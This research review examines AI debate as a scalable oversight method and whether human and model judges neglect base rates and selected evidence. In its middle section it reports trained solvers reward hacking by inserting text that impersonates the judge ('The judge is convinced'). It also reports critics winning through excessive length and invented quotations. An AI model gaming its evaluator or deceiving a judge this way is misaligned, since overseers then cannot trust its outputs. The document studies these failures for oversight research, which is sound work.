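Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that when a weaker model could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting that model answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for when debate does help. In their debates, one model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and arguing for its view. A weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In the consultancies, the model defended its answer without a critic.

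The table shows how much debate raised the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns come from transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, and show how often it had worked through the problem on its own.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
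|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In those two pairings, the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. The critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked would have gained little from it. Because the two problems occurred together, it isn't possible to tell from five pairings which mattered more.

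Where debate helped, it cut the judge's approval rate for incorrect answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged.

If a critic names an input on which a computer program fails, the judge can check the claim by tracing what the program does with it. But a judge can directly check only part of a base-rate argument. Counting flagged payments, for example, can't settle whether a disputed payment is typical of them.

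### What debaters learn from a model judge

Unlike Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, in 2026 experiments on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to write solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were correct. The judge stayed the same throughout training. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which won when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

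When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. In a version with a weakened judge, the comments included the line "The judge is convinced". Solvers trained with a critic did not learn these tricks.

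Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the solver for true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. This matters more in practice because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

Critics also exploited the judge. In early trials without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and restricting it to short replies, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to the stronger judge's level, so rebuttals can be useful in training even though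 they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. They rewarded a second critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy. Similarly, an honest debater may get little reward for pointing out a base rate, even when it knows that the base rate settles the question.

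The word limit that restrained the critics could also give an honest debater too few words to explain why a base rate applies to the disputed payment.

### Models that start with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues had models as well as people judge their debates about scientific and technological achievements. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop and the changes for the other five models could be due to chance. Most of the larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could not raise their accuracy much.

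The researchers also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. People were much easier to correct, since 35% of those who began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The models may have been following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments, so telling a model what to believe is a poor way to imitate a biased person.

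When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Mixed panels of seven judges showed the opposite pattern, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. But mixing models would not help if every model on the panel underweighted base rates.

### Base rates in current models

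Older language models often neglected base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models improved rapidly on questions about beliefs and probability in general. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured the prior weight directly. Jhang gave models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the error rates of a test. Their prior weights were close to 1, and their answers were almost exactly right. These models therefore do much better than people on average on problems like the audit.

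The results varied more when Jhang put the numbers into short stories. A reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, was off by less than half a percentage point on average. Four models with reasoning disabled were off by 11 to 26 points when asked for a single estimate. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had been nearly perfect on the plainly stated problems. When it answered in percentages, 44% of its answers repeated one of the percentages in the story, much as many people answer 80% to the cab problem.

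The stories may not be the only cause. Jhang asked for many of these answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, and the prompts left the models less room to work through the problem. In a later experiment with four models, asking for the arithmetic step by step cut the average error on Bayesian problems from 5.1 points to 0.8, while asking for five weighted estimates in one reply raised it from 5.1 to 10.5. A developer who uses a small judge without reasoning to save money could therefore reintroduce an error that larger reasoning models mostly avoid.

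### From a puzzle to an argument

Even Jhang's stories give the model every number it needs, and nobody argues that the base rate is irrelevant. A debate judge has to notice that the base rate matters and keep considering it while an opponent presents something else.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models combine their initial leaning with a suggestion. They recorded how likely a model was to give each possible answer to an arithmetic problem, then had a user or a software tool propose an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127. The model should give its initial leaning full weight, or 1, when combining it with the new evidence. The nine models tested gave it a weight between 0.20 and 0.65.

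This prior is the model's own leaning rather than a stated statistic, so the figures don't contradict Jhang's. But they raise the possibility that a judge would calculate the right probability and then abandon it when a debater proposes another answer. If the same weights applied to the base rate in the audit, the judge would put the chance of fraud between 59% and 89%, and the honest debater would lose.

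Being able to check answers didn't reliably stop the models from adopting wrong ones either. On one set of logic problems, they adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. This failure differs from that of Elasky and colleagues' weaker judges, which did too little checking.

A judge may also accept a statistic but think less of the debater who cites it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had performed surgery. The models' estimates of who was the doctor came close to Bayes' rule. This is weak evidence that they use base rates well, because they almost always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at zero, which means that whoever performed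 the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the base rate. When the models evaluated a person who had reasoned in the same way, they condemned that person more strongly than people do. An honest debater might meet the same reaction when citing a base rate about a social group, but probably not when citing one about something like invoices.

It is hard to tell from verdicts alone what persuades a model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as legal judges and found that some were much easier to persuade than others. Legal content seemed to play some role, but the study could not measure how much of the persuasion was due to content and how much to rhetoric.

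### Selected evidence

Much less is known about selection neglect in models. The closest study is *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which gave models all or only part of the evidence for an answer. Partial evidence raised their confidence much as complete evidence did, though by less.

That pattern could be reasonable, since part of a good case is still evidence. The test suggested for human judges, which varies only how many software trials the debater chose from, would show whether models neglect selection. A model that is good at arithmetic may still neglect it, because the model must first realise that the number of unseen trials matters. Many of Enke's participants left the missing numbers out of their calculations even though they could do the sums.

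### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers could also use models to simulate human judges and find out cheaply which arguments people undervalue. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict people's decisions, using 9,831 choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the rational choice, the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rational choice and only 0.61 with people's actual choices.

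A simulation with this fault would make debate look safer than it is. In the audit, a simulation that put the judges' average prior weight at 0.80 when it was really 0.70 would predict a majority for the honest debater when real judges would favour the opponent. Researchers might not notice the error, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. When GPT-4o and people inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, their inferences correlated at 0.97.

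In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models instructed to act like people reproduced human biases, a more encouraging result than in earlier work. But they mostly failed to predict how those biases changed after a more complex conversation, which matters here because debates are complex conversations. The biases may also have been easy to reproduce because the choice problems are common in training data.

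Models that simulate people also tend to make them too alike. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, reports that models underestimate how much human opinions vary and drift towards the middle. A simulation in which every judge gave the base rate the average weight would miss the people who use base rates fully, and could predict no votes for an honest debater who would win some from real judges.

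### Removing, moving or hiding the error

Replacing the human judge with a strong reasoning model would probably remove ordinary base-rate neglect on a question like the audit. Given the counts, the model should calculate 27% and side with the honest debater. This is an inference from Jhang's puzzles, since none of these experiments had debaters dispute a base rate.

Training would then reward debaters for finding the new judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' critics succeeded first with length and later with invented quotations. With base rates, debaters might instead dispute which reference class applies or whether the figures are genuine, where a model's skill at arithmetic is less useful. If the model only assists a human judge by calculating the 27%, the person still has to decide whether to accept that number over the story.

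If a model is trained to predict human verdicts, its agreement with people would not reveal base-rate neglect that it copied from them. Suppose people judge 100 debates and get 30 wrong by neglecting the base rate. A model that copies every verdict agrees with them in all 100 debates but is right in only 70. A model that follows Bayes' rule and gets every debate right agrees with them in only 70. Developers who choose the judge that agrees most with people would pick the first model. To find out that it is less accurate, they would need to test both on debates whose correct answers they already know.

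## Trials of training and aids for judges

Developers could keep human judges but train them, select the best ones or change the debate so that a base rate is harder to overlook. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell saw this freedom as an advantage over most social science, which aims to learn how people reason in everyday life. Debate designers can teach judges to reason better and stop using those who don't, as long as this doesn't bias the remaining group in some new way.

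### Teaching people about samples

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample tends to be a better guide to the population it came from. Some of their 347 participants read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and others did both, which took about 25 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better.

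Untrained people used a statistical idea in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% after the explanation, 54% after the examples and 64% after both. Trained people were also more likely to use the ideas correctly, so the share of answers with good statistical reasoning rose from 23% to 46%.

Another group read only a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief example, and did no better than people who had read nothing. Enke's one-line hint worked much better, perhaps because it specified which numbers people were forgetting. An honest debater who mentions a statistical principle in passing may achieve as little as the definition did.

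The training carried over to new topics. People reasoned statistically about slot machines and lotteries far more often than about choosing a college, but training increased statistical reasoning by about the same amount in both cases. In a further experiment with 166 students, training worked equally well whether or not the worked examples came from the same kind of problem as the test. This is encouraging for debate, because nobody can train judges on every topic.

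These tests came straight after the training. To see whether the effect lasts, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking a statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and pretended to be surveying opinions on sport. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the following season. A good answer is a kind of selection argument, because the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional year, and exceptional years are partly luck. The share of statistical answers rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about batting averages it rose from 50% to 70%, but the course made no difference on two other questions.

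Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems that almost no untrained person answers statistically, citing Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 problems and the welfare story of Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett as examples. This seriously limits their results, which provide the least evidence about the errors that a dishonest debater would most like to exploit.

### Teaching people to use base rates

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer tutorial to train people on base-rate problems. One version taught people to turn percentages into counts, and the other taught them to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Both skills transferred to new problems about equally well, but people who had learned to construct counts did better at first and kept more of the skill over time. Learning to convert percentages into counts may help more than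 being given the counts, because changing the format of the problem had no effect by itself when Kaplan and Du tried to reproduce the laboratory findings with statistics students.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce several biases. Participants watched a video of about 30 minutes or played a computer game for about an hour. Both taught people to consider base rates, among other strategies. The game also let people make biased decisions and then showed them how biased they had been. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% 8 or 12 weeks later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

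One of the six biases was judging probability by resemblance, which Kahneman and Tversky used to explain base-rate neglect. But these percentages don't measure prior weights, so we have to guess what they would mean for a debate. Suppose the game closed 32% of the gap between a judge's prior weight and 1. A judge who started at 0.45 would reach 0.63, put the chance of fraud in the audit at 61% and still vote for the wrong side. A judge who started at 0.68 would reach 0.78 and vote correctly. If the improvement then shrank to 24%, the second judge would put the chance of fraud at 49%, which is just low enough to still vote correctly.

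A trial by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues suggests that such training can affect decisions outside the laboratory. According to their summary, reproduced in MindBlog's *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019), 290 graduate students in professional programs received one training session, either before or after solving a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis. The real launch decision also involved a selection error, because managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged seals and left out the flights without damage.

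In the longest trial, reported in *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned people in a four-year forecasting tournament to receive training or not. The module took less than an hour and taught them, among other things, to find a group of similar past events and start from its base rate. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better in each year. If Rahman and colleagues' debate judges improved by the same proportion, their score of 0.231 would fall to between 0.206 and 0.217. That gain is modest, and the base-rate lesson can account for only part of it, because the module also covered how to revise a forecast and combine evidence.

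### Practice and prompts

Experience alone may not teach the general lesson. In *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) had 100 people with some university training in the life or social sciences play a game about experiments. Each round showed data from a treated group and an untreated group, starting with 10 points in each and growing in steps to 320. Players earned money for correctly deciding whether the treatment worked, and they could answer at once or wait for more data.

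Players improved over 80 rounds, and 38% of them said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But they did no better afterwards on a quiz about sample size, regardless of how much they had improved at the game. Only two people had got more than four of its six relevant questions right. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding explicit instruction, which fits the success of Fong and colleagues' explanations. Similarly, a judge who learns from feedback on debates about invoices may get better only at judging debates about invoices.

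A simpler option is to make the judge think before each verdict. Obrecht and Chesney (2016), in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, gave 438 students problems such as this one. A researcher picks Paul at random from 997 nurses and 3 doctors. He lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he a nurse or a doctor? "Doctor" would be the better answer only if this description were more than 332 times as common among doctors as among nurses.

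Obrecht and Chesney asked students whether Paul was a doctor or a nurse, on a scale from 1 (very confident that he is a doctor) to 6 (very confident that he is a nurse). Before answering, students rated the strength of an argument from the base rate, an argument from Paul's description, both or neither. Rating the base-rate argument raised the average answer from 2.57 to 2.91. Rating the argument from the description also raised it, from 2.61 to 2.86, although that argument favoured the wrong answer, doctor. Evaluating either argument seems to have helped, and Obrecht and Chesney conclude that people neglect base rates partly because they don't stop to deliberate.

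The middle of the scale is 3.5, so the students still leaned towards "doctor", even those who rated an argument for each side, as a debate judge would. Among the students who were better with numbers, the average was 3.19 after both arguments and 2.76 after none. Some arguments also explained that the base rate mattered because a random draw is much more likely to produce a nurse. Students rated these arguments as stronger, but the explanations had no detectable effect on their answers. A debate judge could therefore rate an honest debater's explanation highly and still vote for the other side.

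### Superjudges

Some people may need less help than others. Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. These amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. They stayed accurate for years, so their early success wasn't just luck. Their skill also depended on methods that other people could learn and practise.

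Later results from the same research support the analogy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that skill was surprisingly consistent over two years. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness helped predict this skill. Mellers et al. found that probability training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together improved accuracy. But forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, and debate judges often won't. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges don't, then checking whether people who do well on one subject also do well on others.

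They also listed ways to identify good judges without knowing the correct answers, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges. For an error that most judges make, this method would favor the candidates who make it too. Comparing judges with people who have had more time to think would be safer if extra time corrected the error, but Obrecht and Chesney's results suggest that it does so only in part.

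Qualifications are also an imperfect guide. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett found in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning. Yet fewer than 20% of doctors solved the medical problem that Guthrie and colleagues compared with the barrel problem they gave to judges. A direct test of judging is a better guide, provided it is long enough.

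Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates judge base-rate debates correctly 90% of the time, and the other 900 guess. With ten test debates and a pass mark of eight, about 93 good judges and 49 guessers pass, so 65% of those who pass are good judges. With 20 debates and a pass mark of 16, about 96 good judges and 5 guessers pass, which raises the share to 95%. The short test has the same weakness as the alarm in the audit, because good judges are as rare among the candidates as frauds are among payments.

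### What a panel can and cannot fix

Panels are another way to get more accurate verdicts from ordinary judges. If judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time and a majority of 21 is right 83% of the time. But if a shared error makes each judge right only 40% of the time, adding judges makes the verdict less accurate, and the majority is right 29% of the time with seven judges and 17% with 21.

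Overall accuracy can hide the harm a majority vote does in debates that most judges get wrong. Suppose judges are right in 80% of ordinary debates and 40% of debates that turn on a base rate, with equal numbers of each, so their overall accuracy is 60%. A panel of seven would be right in 97% of the ordinary debates and 29% of the base-rate debates, or 63% overall. It would reach 71% if judges were 60% accurate in every debate. Developers who looked only at the overall figure would see a small improvement and might not notice that accuracy in base-rate debates had fallen from 40% to 29%.

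Training and panels work well together when training comes first. If training raises each judge's accuracy on base-rate debates from 40% to 55%, the accuracy of a panel of seven rises from 29% to 61%. The panel gains more than each judge does because training has moved the judges past 50%, the accuracy above which majority voting helps.

### Aids built into the debate

Training helps only if judges remember it when they need it, whereas a debate's rules can help with every verdict. The table lists five possible aids. Judges in the debate experiments described above had some version of two, and the other three are proposals based on research outside debate.

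| Aid | Use in debate experiments | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restating figures as counts | Proposal | Counts usually help in the laboratory, but Kaplan and Du found no effect of format in a classroom |
| Verified sources | Used in part: debaters quoted from texts that judges couldn't see | Debate improved accuracy in these experiments, though on questions about stories |
| A duty to say how examples were chosen | Proposal | Enke's hint and Koehler and Mercer's cue reduced selection neglect |
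| A checklist before the verdict | Proposal | Obrecht and Chesney's rating task slightly increased the use of base rates |
| Questions to the debaters | Used by Rahman and colleagues, and informally by Irving and Askell | Neither tested how much the questions themselves contributed |

Suppose a judge has all five aids. Without them, this judge would give the base rate half its weight and put the chance of fraud in the audit at 72%. The rules require debaters to state figures as counts of cases like the one in dispute. The dishonest debater can still say that the alarm caught 18 of the 20 frauds, but must add that 49 of the 67 payments it flagged were honest. The judge doubts these numbers and looks them up in the company's audit records, which neither debater can edit.

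The dishonest debater then describes the empty office. The rules also require the debater to say where the story came from, and the debater admits to reading the files on all 18 frauds that the alarm caught and picking the most suspicious one. The judge now knows the story is about a different payment and can set it aside.

Next, the judge asks whether anything sets the disputed payment apart from the other 66. The honest debater replies that the supplier has worked with the company for years, and the records confirm it. At the rates given earlier, about 7 of the 47 flagged payments to established suppliers were fraudulent, so the chance of fraud falls from 27% to 15%. If the supplier had been new, the chance would have risen to 53%, and the judge would have been right to vote for fraud. The question is good because the answer could have helped either side.

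Before voting, the judge fills in a checklist covering how many similar payments were fraudulent, who checked that figure, how the debaters chose their examples, and what evidence is specific to this payment. On the last line, the judge writes a probability, in this case 15%. The system turns any figure below 50% into a vote against fraud. This guards against people's reluctance to decide on statistics alone.

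Debaters will look for ways around such rules. A debater that has to explain how it chose an example could just say that the example was relevant. With AI debaters, the system could instead record which files each debater opened and show the judge how many there were. Under the rule on counts, debaters can still dispute the reference class.

Cross-examination might help to close these loopholes. According to UK AISI, Barnes and Christiano proposed it in 2020 after finding that debaters could win with ambiguous language. A debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument developed afterwards, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. In the audit, the honest debater could take a copy saved before anyone mentioned the 67 flagged payments and ask how many of them it would expect to be fraudulent. The method is hard to test with people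 because they can't return to an earlier state of mind. More recent experiments with human debaters, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, haven't used it.

All these aids take time. Irving and Askell wanted each debate in their informal trials to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes to judge, and thought that training an advanced system might need thousands or tens of thousands of people. For someone who judges 100 debates of 15 minutes each, an hour of training adds 4% to the work, while a three-minute checklist used in every debate adds 20%. UK AISI lists as an open question whether giving people more time to reflect is worth getting fewer verdicts.

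### Trusting statistics too much

Training judges not to ignore statistics could make them easier to mislead with bad ones. A debater may have invented the base rate they cite, or searched through many reference classes for a convenient figure.

Fong and colleagues looked for a similar overcorrection. In one of their problems, a brewery tests 300 cases of new bottles just after its mechanics have serviced the bottling machine. The sample is large, but it is a poor guide to how the bottles will do on an ordinary day. Someone who has just learned that small samples are unreliable might complain about the sample's size and overlook the servicing. About 10% of people complained about the size, whether or not they had been trained.

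People could wrongly object to a sample's size on seven problems. Hardly anyone did so on three of them, and on three others about 16% of trained people and 10% of untrained people did. Overcorrection was therefore fairly rare after a short course on one principle. But Fong and colleagues counted mistaken complaints about sample size, which doesn't tell us whether training made people better at noticing a biased sample. Also, nobody was trying to exploit what the participants had learned.

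PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that the trial with the Challenger case eases this worry, since training made students more likely to choose the best solution. But in that case the solution that confirmed the students' first hypothesis was wrong, so training them to reject every first hypothesis would have produced the same improvement. A trial can detect overcorrection only if it includes cases where the newly learned habit gives the wrong answer.

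To test base-rate arguments, researchers could use four versions of the audit debate. In each, one debater argues that the flagged payment is probably legitimate because only 2% of transactions are fraudulent.

| What is true | Chance of fraud | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% rate is correct and applies to this payment | 27% | Honest |
| The debater invented the 2%, and the records show 20% | 82% | Fraudulent |
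| The rate is 2% overall, but this payment went to a new supplier | 53% | Fraudulent |
| The 2% rate applies, but details of this payment are ten times as common among flagged frauds as among honest flagged payments | 79% | Fraudulent |

A judge who always sides with the debater citing a base rate will be right in the first version and wrong in the other three. This judge would get a perfect score in a trial that used only the first version. Judges also need a fair chance to find the problem, so the false rate must be checkable and someone must mention the new supplier.

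Researchers should report the results for sound and unsound statistical arguments separately. Suppose that, before training, judges accept 50% of sound base-rate arguments and 20% of unsound ones. After training, they accept 70% and 45%. If 80% of the arguments in the trial are sound, accuracy rises from 56% to 67%, and the training looks like a success. If only half are sound, accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5%. With these numbers, training helps only when more than about 56% of the arguments are sound.

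That share won't stay fixed in debate training. If judges become easier to persuade with statistics, debaters will learn to use more of them, including false and badly chosen ones, and training that helped judges at first could start to do harm. Researchers would therefore have to train the debaters against the trained judges and then test those judges again. They would also need a comparison group of untrained judges, which Bishop and colleagues' study lacked. Some months later, they would need to test the judges on unfamiliar subjects, because judges may remember that statistics are important but forget how to check them.
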